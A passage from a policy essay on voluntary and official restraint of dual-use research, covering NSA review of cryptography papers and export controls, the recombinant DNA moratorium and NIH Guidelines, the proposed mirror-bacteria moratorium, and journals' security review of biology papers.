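The press supported Davida and the Seattle engineers, and the government withdrew both orders within months. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, told *Science* that the order against Davida had been a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in the open literature. Middle managers had made the decision, and the agency had no internal procedure for challenging them. But Inman requested the scrambler order himself, choosing to "err on the side of national security", according to an NSA history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on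 Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

The Act applies only to people who seek a patent, so researchers can avoid it by publishing without applying for one. If they publish first and apply later, an order may come too late to keep the work secret. This happened to Shamir and two Israeli colleagues with a method that lets a person prove their identity without revealing anything an eavesdropper could reuse. They applied for an American patent in July 1986 and lectured on the method in three parts of the world that summer. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered them to warn every American they had told about the method and to report the names of any foreigners they had told. According to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, the order came about because the application contained the words "potential military applications" and was therefore sent to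 all the defence agencies. Computer scientists telephoned contacts at the NSA, and the order was lifted within two days. The NSA declined to comment at the time, but the NSA history confirms that the agency helped to lift the order.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman had become director within days of Meyer's letter. He first sought a law, and the agency's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, with prison for violators. Congress and the Carter White House were moving away from such restrictions, and the bill never became law. The export rules were no substitute, because the Justice Department had concluded that using them to restrain scientists' publications in advance was unconstitutional.

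So Inman tried persuasion. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf", until a university official asked the faculty what they would do if Inman were telling the truth about the danger. The discussion then turned to compromises, and the faculty asked for an honest broker. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director, and in 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money.

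Its nine members were mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. They had no security clearances and did not ask for any. They first considered a compulsory scheme but rejected it, partly because, without access to secrets, they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and partly because they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a request.

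Early in 1981 the group recommended a two-year trial. The NSA would consult the professional societies, announce which subjects concerned it, and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly and explain any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the matter to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The committee could only advise, and neither authors nor publishers had to take part or comply. The procedure was therefore not prior restraint in the legal sense, although the NSA history calls it "a procedure for prior restraint".

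Hellman, until then one of the agency's fiercest critics, voted for the plan. Only Davida dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. Above all, he thought the agency was wrong about where the danger lay, because banks and companies without good encryption were exposed to spies and thieves. The NSA, he wrote, should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". An NSF advisory panel took a similar view that July, calling the scheme unnecessary and unprecedented.

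The critics also had reason to doubt the NSA's motives. The agency protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, and stronger public ciphers make foreign communications harder to break. Academics already suspected it of weakening the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) prints written answers in which the agency stated that it had never attempted to impose any weakness on DES. According to the agency's own history, however, it had tried to persuade IBM, which designed the cipher, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and settled for 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so a 48-bit key would have been 65,536 times easier to search for than a 64-bit one.

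While the study group was meeting, researchers learned from a dispute over funding that the NSA had other ways to control their work. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund the cryptographic part of his research, and Inman then telephoned to offer him NSA money. Adleman refused because he feared that the NSA might classify his results. After a decision at the White House, both agencies continued to fund the field, but the NSF's grant required Adleman to report anything that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while the government reviewed it. When Rivest's grant came up, MIT objected to the wording because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. It negotiated a milder version.

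### How many papers, and how many objections

Foley, citing a congressional hearing, reports that 25 papers had been submitted by March 1982, without mishap. Later that year Wallerstein put the total at about 46. He wrote that the NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and that the authors and the agency settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. In a 1983 article, Landau reported 35 papers, with "minor changes" to two. By January 1988 the total had passed 500. The agency would no longer give exact figures and admitted only that it had asked for changes to "a small number", though Landau learned of at least one researcher who had dropped a publication at its request. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman told Markoff that the agency approved about 93 per cent of submissions (*Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). If that rate held for the first 500 papers, the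 agency had objections to around 35, which is more than "a small number" suggests.

These figures come largely from the agency, and later reports repeat one another. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found few requests for changes and no lasting chilling effect on research, but it cites a 1994 panel report from ACM, a computing society, which cites Landau. Still, the ACM panel included academic cryptographers, who would probably have known if the agency had been putting heavy pressure on their colleagues. By then the review, which began as a two-year trial, had run for fourteen years. NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on open research, had not affected it because the review was voluntary.

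No one can count the papers that authors never sent in, or the ideas they avoided. Some computer scientists told Landau that even voluntary review had a chilling effect. The ACM encouraged authors to submit their papers to the NSA but did not ask whether they had.

Wallerstein thought the arrangement depended on unusual conditions. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was itself an expert user of cryptography, and few papers worried it. But because authors submitted papers to the agency and a journal at the same time, the NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper could be published before anyone had stopped it.

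### Merkle's cipher

The paper that did get out, in 1989, was a modest one by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood silently beside Hellman in 1977. Merkle, who by then worked for Xerox in California, described ciphers that ran fast in ordinary software, at a time when most encryption needed expensive equipment. The paper also discussed the design of S-boxes, the substitution tables inside ciphers such as DES, a subject on which the NSA had restricted publication.

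Xerox gave the paper to the government while seeking a licence to export a program, so the objection may not have come through the voluntary scheme. According to Xerox executives, NSA officials said they would prefer that the paper not be published. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. Xerox insisted that it had decided not to publish for business reasons, not because of pressure from the agency. John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, gave a different account in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989). He had heard that a division of Xerox sold a lot of equipment to the NSA, and that the agency had threatened to take its business elsewhere.

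Merkle had given copies of the paper to several colleagues for comment, and one of them passed it to Gilmore. On 13 July Gilmore posted it on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that reached more than 8,000 sites. He explained that he sold nothing to the NSA. Merkle wrote to the sites that he disagreed with the posting. Gilmore had broken no law, and Xerox decided not to sue.

If Gilmore's account is right, the agency had more leverage over Xerox than the study group ever gave it over professors. That leverage could not keep the paper secret, because the paper had already gone outside the company for routine comments, and a single reader with no contract to lose could make it public.

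### Export controls and the Bernstein case

Export law had more effect than review because it governed products. ITAR placed most encryption on the Munitions List, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA advised on whether to grant one. In 1996 the list still covered most systems with keys longer than 40 bits. The NSA told Abernathy that it approved over 90 per cent of the licences referred to it, but that figure leaves out products that companies never built because they expected a refusal. Foley notes that American firms had little reason to develop strong encryption they could not sell abroad, while foreign firms could build their own from published American designs. A March 1994 study counted 1,952 encryption products across 33 countries.

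The rules covered information as well as machines. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, a cipher he had devised. Officials told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech, and that requiring a licence was therefore a prior restraint.

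In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal trial court in San Francisco agreed that source code is speech and that the ITAR licensing scheme was unconstitutional. President Clinton had meanwhile moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules, which still required a licence to put source code on the internet but let anyone export the same code printed in a book. Patel ruled against those rules too in 1997. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld that ruling by two votes to one. The majority objected that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and gave applicants no prompt recourse to a judge. It stressed that its reasoning did not cover all software.

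The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. In January 2000 the Commerce Department changed the rules to let companies sell encryption of any key length to most private customers abroad after a single technical review. Programmers could also post publicly available source code if they notified the government. The Ninth Circuit returned the case to Patel without a new ruling, and she dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining provisions against Bernstein's work. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appellate precedent, although people often cite it as having established that code is speech. *Junger v. Daley* is better authority. In that case, the Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules were valid.

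By the late 1990s, the NSA was no longer united against strong public encryption. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) reports that the agency supported looser export rules at that time, and describes quiet work by its defensive branch to make domestic networks more secure.

### Delay, defence and loss

Review of papers is known to have held back very little. At least one result was never published by its author, and Merkle's ciphers were delayed for perhaps a few months, if the objection to Xerox counts as review. Secrecy orders on patents had more varied effects. Davida's device was under one for about two months, while Ross waited nearly 37 years for his patent. Export controls probably held back the use of encryption for much longer, but we can only guess how much safer networks would have been without them.

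The public benefited greatly from research the agency had wanted to contain. By 1991 Apple, AT&T and Microsoft, among others, had bought RSA's signature technology, which lets a recipient check who sent a message, and the government had adopted the technique for its secure telephones. Open research also uncovered faults that secret research had missed. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, an NSA design for telephones that left copies of the keys with two government agencies. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in its protocol. The NSA's secret knowledge had helped the public at least once, when some of its changes to DES strengthened the cipher against an attack that outsiders did not yet know. But other designers could not guard against that attack until outsiders rediscovered it.

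The agency countered that each published advance could teach foreign governments to use better ciphers, or show them that their existing ones were weak. It worried most about poorer countries, which might otherwise have kept buying cipher machines whose messages it could read. New theory could also shorten the working lives of American machines, since some of those in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War. These losses are plausible, but the study group had to take the argument on trust, because a government cannot disclose that it is reading less foreign traffic without alerting its targets.

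Inman later thought he had worried too much. He told Stanford's alumni magazine that, in hindsight, he would have been interested in how quickly the academics could make their systems available rather than in guarding the agency's ability to collect intelligence (quoted in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*, Sean, 2015).

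## Research moratoriums by scientists: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world not to begin certain experiments. The work had not harmed anyone, and the group had no power to stop it. The biologists acted at a much earlier stage than the NSA, which objected to Merkle's paper on ciphers after he had finished it.

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting a piece of DNA out of one organism and joining it to a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the added DNA every time it divides. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, in a cell that already has thousands. But even one gene can make a bacterium resistant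 to an antibiotic.

### The Berg letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already held back some of his own work. He had been joining DNA from different viruses, one of which causes tumours in animals. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, worried that the tumour genes might get into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them there, but he stopped because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

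In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks of recombinant DNA. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee replied in a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that it was judging potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile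 experiments might never take place.

Time's *Doomsday* noted that scientists had not tried to police themselves in this way since the physicists' appeal of 1939. Szilard wanted physicists to keep working but hide their results, whereas Berg's committee asked scientists to stop the work and did not ask them to withhold results. The committee also had advantages that Szilard lacked. Its eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had put the first antibiotic-resistance plasmids of this kind into *E. coli*, so the request came partly from people with a lot to lose by it. A meeting was also planned, so everyone knew the date by which to expect a decision. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine states that all of them observed the moratorium.

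### Asilomar

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers drafted a statement on the third day. On the last day the participants argued over it section by section and voted on the amended proposals by a show of hands.

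The Asilomar participants agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as safety cabinets and air locks, and the use of bacteria and plasmids too feeble to survive outside the laboratory. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* still listed experiments to put off, chiefly those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes. The participants wanted the rules to be strictest at first, and expected that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they feared.

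### How the NIH Guidelines worked

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended, and it debated three drafts of detailed rules. NIH (1976) issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, and they bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone who held its grants or contracts. Other federal agencies soon adopted them.

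The Guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a physical and a biological containment level. The physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility where scientists worked through glove ports. P3 required the whole laboratory to draw air inwards. The biological levels, EK1 to EK3, were named after K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK1 was the standard strain, and EK2 was a version so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, scientists also had to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

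Researchers chose the combination of containment measures based on where the DNA came from, how well it had been purified and studied, and what would carry it. DNA from primates required more containment than DNA from fish or insects, partly because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

Responsibility was divided in a similar way. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the lead scientist assessed the hazard, and a university committee checked on the institution's behalf that the scientist could meet the requirements. NIH obtained an independent assessment before funding the work. The national committee had to certify the weakened strains used in riskier experiments. Anyone who broke the rules could lose their funding. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, also planned to ask journal editors to have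 authors describe their containment in their papers, which would have made publication a second check on the laboratory.

### Relaxation from 1978 to 1982

In 1976 NIH already had reasons to think that an escaped organism would usually die out. Bacteria are well adapted to their surroundings, so an extra gene is more likely to slow their growth than to help them. NIH calculated that a modified strain that made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival would fall to one part in a million in 207 generations, or about eight days at one generation an hour. Antibiotic resistance was an exception because it can help a bacterium survive, which was one reason to treat experiments involving it differently.

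In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the *E. coli* strain K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. On 22 December 1978 NIH issued revised Guidelines that lowered containment for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. NIH then loosened the rules three more times, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of all studies used, and let many researchers notify only their local committee. It relaxed the rules further in November 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work altogether.

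In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the Guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the national committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and kept prior review for certain experiments.

The evidence for all this was good but incomplete. By 1983 scientists had produced millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot could report no demonstrated hazard. But scientists did the early work under strict containment, so its safety record could not show what would have happened without containment. NIH also proposed its formal programme of risk experiments only in April 1979, four months after the first big relaxation of the rules, so that relaxation rested largely on expert judgement. The experts seem to have been right, and the original rules were probably stricter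 than necessary.

The national committee eventually lost its role as well, though the local committees remain. NIH (2018) proposed to remove the national committee from the Guidelines, along with its reviews of gene transfer into patients, and the final changes took effect in April 2019 (NIH, 2019).

### Scientists as their own judges

Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected to NIH writing the rules for recombinant DNA research because it also paid for most of that research. He saw this as an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The 1975 Asilomar meeting was open to a similar complaint, since its organisers controlled the invitations and did not want anyone to copy or distribute the tapes. Inf'OGM, a French group that follows genetically modified organisms,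 describes both that meeting and a 2025 successor as closed gatherings of selected participants.

NIH responded by adding outsiders to the national and local committees. The national committee began with 14 scientists and had 25 members after the 1978 revision, at least six of them from fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment. Each local committee had to include two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Fredrickson doubted that laypeople could follow the science, but came to support the change when he saw that it reduced political conflict.

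A review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided a better answer to Chargaff, because people with no stake in the field reached much the same conclusion as the scientists. In 1976 the city council halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. None of the members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

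Another criticism, that Asilomar ignored weapons and ethics, is only partly fair. Ethical and legal concerns were one of the conference's five subjects, but weapons were not, and the final statement dealt with accidents. In 1976 NIH called deliberate misuse hypothetical and cited a letter in which the government's arms control agency told Baltimore that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited making weapons with recombinant DNA. The national committee gave the same reason in June 1982 for refusing to add a ban on weapons work to the Guidelines. The treaty settled the legal question but did not help local committees recognise experiments that somebody else could misuse. NIH acknowledged that altering human heredity raised serious ethical questions and left them to wider public discussion.

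The most persistent gap in the NIH guidelines was their coverage of industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because NIH could revise them more easily than a law. From January 1980, companies could voluntarily register experiments with NIH, and Johnson reports that most chose to follow the guidelines. Several cities and two states, New York and Maryland, made them compulsory. Elsewhere, a company that took no federal money could ignore them without breaking any federal law on recombinant DNA.

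### The draft replacement of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines after 50 years. The Guidelines apply to research that uses recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells or organisms, toxins, or prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease). The policy would therefore cover a laboratory that grows a dangerous natural virus without altering it.

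The draft is looser than the Guidelines in other places. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that it no longer covers genetically modified plants. It also lets one member or a small group approve some lower-risk work on behalf of a local committee, which the Guidelines forbid. But it would require institutions to post every incident report on a public website, including reports too minor to send to NIH.

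The policy would bind any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. It would still not cover companies and institutes without such funding, and NIH asked the public how to encourage them to comply voluntarily. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled a final version for the fall. The policy would take effect six months after NIH published it, and the current Guidelines apply until then.

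### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and every molecule would have to flip at once, but a laboratory might someday build one. The organisms were still hypothetical in November 2026, when *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect them.

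In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They explained that immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape and might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many other predators might not be able to digest it. It could then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many kinds of plants and animals, including people. The scientists called their analysis uncertain but could not rule out this outcome. They thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away.

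The signatories included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the genome scientists Craig Venter and George Church, and immunologists, ecologists and plant biologists from several countries, including China and India. Most had been sceptical at first. Some had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves, and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up work on a mirror cell after studying the risks, as Common Dreams reported from an interview in the *Guardian*. The idea that such organisms might resist attack by normal life goes back to a 1992 letter in *Science*, according to Smith (2025) in *Opening remarks*.

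The group recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at making mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also wanted to stop anyone from making certain key components, such as a complete mirror genome. It proposed no new limits on most work with individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

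### Objections and later meetings

John Glass, one of the signatories, later said that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). There is less agreement on what to do about it. At a National Academies workshop in September 2025, individual speakers argued that natural barriers might prevent a mirror organism from ever reproducing by itself, that experts disagreed widely about the risk, and that it was too early to choose measures against it. If the barriers are real, a ban on mirror bacteria does little harm, since it forbids something impossible. The objection is stronger against controls on components and enabling technology, which could hinder useful chemistry to prevent a danger that may not exist.

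Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies the policy effects of future science, took a middle position. According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), he favoured a few clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global rules, and treated mirror biology as a case where public stories can go beyond the science.

Other meetings differed over what was still undecided. At a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, Margaret Buckingham, who chairs its ethics committee, declared that research to create mirror life should not go ahead. More than 125 people attended a workshop run by Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, where, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), they discussed how oversight could develop alongside the science rather than whether the work should ever happen.

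The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that works with the scientists who wrote the warning, helped pay for that workshop and had requested the one at the National Academies. Chargaff's complaint applies here in a milder form, because people who already hold a view on mirror bacteria are sponsoring much of the debate. But their interest is opposite to that of the scientists at Asilomar, who wanted to resume their work.

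By publishing their analysis, the 38 scientists also risked creating an attention hazard. RAND, an American research organisation, defends openness in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, arguing that secrecy is not feasible when materials and skills are spread around the world, and that it would make rival countries suspicious of each other. The long lead time also supports publication, because nobody could use the warning to make mirror bacteria soon.

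### A pause and a permanent refusal

Berg's committee asked for a delay while scientists worked out how to proceed, and most of the research resumed after seven months. The influenza researchers who suspended their H5N1 work in 2012 also intended to resume it. "Confronting risks of mirror life" sets no end date and argues that the capability to create mirror bacteria should never exist unless new evidence overturns its conclusions.

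That evidence will be harder to get than it was for recombinant DNA. Biologists learned that recombinant bacteria were manageable largely through experience, making them under strict containment at first and relaxing the rules as nothing went wrong. The decisive experiment for mirror bacteria would be to make them, which is what the proposed moratorium would prevent. Researchers can still test how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules. The results might strengthen or weaken the case for a moratorium, but they probably can't settle how a whole organism would behave in a forest or a human body.

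The two groups also disagree about containment. Asilomar's main technical idea was to use weakened bacteria, which made it possible to end the pause. Adamala and colleagues reject the equivalent for mirror life because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, and because another scientist could remove the built-in weakness once the organism existed. The second reason concerns deliberate misuse, which Asilomar left out and which a physical barrier around the first laboratory would not prevent.

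So far the mirror moratorium has been easy to keep, because hardly anyone has had to give up a project. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In 1974, by contrast, several groups were about to start the experiments that Berg's committee wanted to stop. The mirror moratorium will be harder to keep if the technology matures and a laboratory sees a medical or commercial reason to continue. Competitors would then have to keep a voluntary promise for decades instead of months.

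Some of the authors have written in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough and that governments must turn it into lasting policy. The United States began to do this in 2026 by banning federal funding for dangerous biological research, including work on mirror organisms. Like the NIH Guidelines, the funding ban does not apply to companies spending their own money, and it has no force abroad. RAND therefore wants the US government to work first with the other major scientific powers, especially China.

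## Journals and preprint servers as security reviewers

Journals intervene much later in the research process than Berg's committee or the critics of mirror bacteria wanted to. Still, after 2001 some biology journals agreed to review papers for security risks as well as quality.

Two events in 2001 pushed journals into reviewing papers for security risks. Researchers in Australia looking for a way to control mouse pests reported making a strain of mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. Later that year, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. A 2002 paper on why smallpox is much more virulent than the virus used in its vaccine added to the alarm. According to the National Academies, critics thought such papers could give terrorists a "roadmap".

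Nobody had shown that the anthrax attacker needed information from a journal. There is better evidence that al-Qaeda used published research. Its deputy leader began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications, according to RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). The planned attack never happened. The articles al-Qaeda used were probably ordinary microbiology, which a security review would have let through.

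### The editors' statement of 2003

Some authors worried before their editors did. Defrancesco's *Bioterrorism papers under scrutiny* reports that they asked to leave out crucial details that might help a bioterrorist. But other scientists cannot repeat an experiment from a paper that omits such details, so in July 2002 Ronald Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), asked the National Academy of Sciences to bring publishers together to discuss a common policy.

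The Congressional Research Service recorded that in March 2002 the White House told agencies to check whether they were disclosing information about weapons of mass destruction, and that the Defense Department drafted a rule to extend its information controls to basic research. The Scientist's *Science publishing versus security* (2003) describes life scientists at the Academy's workshop on 9 January 2003 as preparing for possible restrictions. A voluntary policy might therefore protect the journals from a compulsory one.

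A smaller group met the next day, and in February 2003 it issued the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. Only about half of the 32 signatories are listed as journal editors, although the Congressional Research Service calls it a statement by 32 editors. The other signatories included officials from the White House science office and the Energy Department, and Ariella Rosengard, lead author of the 2002 smallpox paper.

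The signatories committed to publishing research in enough detail for others to reproduce it. They also promised to deal responsibly with security problems in the papers they received, and encouraged journals to design a process for reviewing such papers. They accepted that an editor might sometimes conclude that the harm of publishing outweighed the benefit, in which case "the paper should be modified, or not be published".

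Nearly all the participants believed that some information was too dangerous to print, but they admitted that they could not yet capture it "with lists or definitions". Each editor therefore had to apply a risk-based rule without a description of the risk. Critics objected that editors and referees could not judge objectively which papers would do more harm than good. They had a point, since a virologist can tell whether an experiment works but usually knows little about what terrorist groups want or can do. In 2017 the National Academies found that journals still had no agreed guidelines for deciding when to change or refuse a paper.

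### The Fink report and the NSABB

Gerald Fink, an MIT geneticist who also signed the editors' statement, chaired a National Research Council committee on the same problem. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, the committee named seven kinds of experiment that deserved closer scrutiny. It proposed that scientists review them from the planning stage onwards, because news of a result spreads before anyone submits a manuscript. The committee still thought a further check by journals was worthwhile, because publication spreads a result most widely, including to people who would misuse it.

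The committee wanted that check to be voluntary. It endorsed NSDD-189, the Reagan directive under which the government should either classify research or leave it open. It also argued that any review process had to be acceptable to a great variety of journals, many of them outside the United States. A British journal might have adopted a shared custom even though American law could not have bound it. But a custom works only if people know about it, and the National Academies concluded in 2017 that most life scientists had little awareness of biosecurity.

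The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed review by publishers as one option, alongside selective classification, a consensus process modelled on Asilomar, and mandatory review by the agencies that fund research.

In response to the Fink report, the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise it on dual-use biology. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* dates the board's formation to early 2004, while the National Academies date it to 2005. John Marburger, the President's science adviser, said its success was not certain, according to The Scientist's *US biosecurity board reviewed*. The board was at work by 30 June 2005, when the editor of *Nature* briefed it on journals' experience in a talk printed as Campbell (2005), *Dual-use results and scientific journals*. The board can recommend that a journal hold back a paper but has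 no legal power to stop publication.

### Botulinum toxin in milk

The first dispute of 2005 arose before the new board could take it up. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu had built a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) accepted their paper and sent proofs to reporters under embargo. An assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services then wrote to object.

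PNAS postponed the paper and extended the reporters' embargo. Representatives of the journal and the Academy met government officials to hear their specific concerns, and the Academy's governing council then decided to publish the article exactly as accepted. The delay lasted about a month. The only addition was a commentary by the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, who suggested that the NSABB use the episode as a case study.

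The government had no power to make the council withhold the paper, and it had objected very late. Reporters already had copies, so withholding the paper would also have meant relying on their discretion.

### The 1918 influenza papers

That autumn *Science* and *Nature* were preparing to publish two papers on the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 40 to 50 million people. The *Science* paper described a reconstruction of the virus. During peer review, someone recognised that publishing it might be controversial, and the journal had the authors consult experts at three federal health offices. The office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services then raised its own concerns, and the NSABB received both papers in September.

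The board recommended publication, with added text on the benefits to public health and an editorial to accompany the papers. It also asked the government to examine how laboratories should contain the 1918 virus. *Science* published its paper on 7 October, so the board's review cannot have taken much more than five weeks. According to the National Academies, the journal supplied the editorial but did not make the recommended changes to the text.

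Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, thought the government had overstepped. In an editorial a week later, he wrote that officials could advise a journal but could not order it to withhold a paper because they found it "sensitive", and that if a paper was too dangerous to publish, they should classify it. He wanted the NSABB to treat its first case as a one-off and go back to developing principles. His position was consistent with the 2003 statement he had signed, which gave editors the power to refuse papers.

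His rule does not cover the most likely kind of hard case, an alarming result that many people in an open university laboratory already know. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that journal editors have almost always published in full, because classification is impractical and there is no recognised category between classified and open. They usually ask for more detail about safety precautions, and often add an editorial on the scientific value of the work.

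### Horsepox

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by researchers at the University of Alberta who had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a threat to people, and the team presented the work as a step towards a better smallpox vaccine. Critics worried about the precedent, because smallpox belongs to the same family and is officially kept in only two laboratories.

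*PLOS ONE*'s committee on dual-use research reviewed the horsepox paper and supported publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* groups the paper with the 1918 virus and 2011 bird flu studies as disputes in which, in each case, editors, journal committees or outside bodies eventually chose to publish. There seems to be no public record of how long the committee took or whether it asked for changes.

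Cutting material from the paper would have achieved less here than in most cases. The researchers had described their success to a World Health Organization committee in November 2016, and newspapers had reported it in 2017. The main hazard was the knowledge that someone could build such a virus, which was public long before the editors made their decision.

### Why journals almost never refuse

Screening is most developed at the microbiology journals. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) automatically checks manuscripts for worrying words and phrases, including the names of pathogens and toxins on the government's control list. Staff also answer a set of questions about each manuscript, and in-house experts make the final assessment, according to *Biorisk Management Case Study*. Only a minority of life science journals have any written policy.

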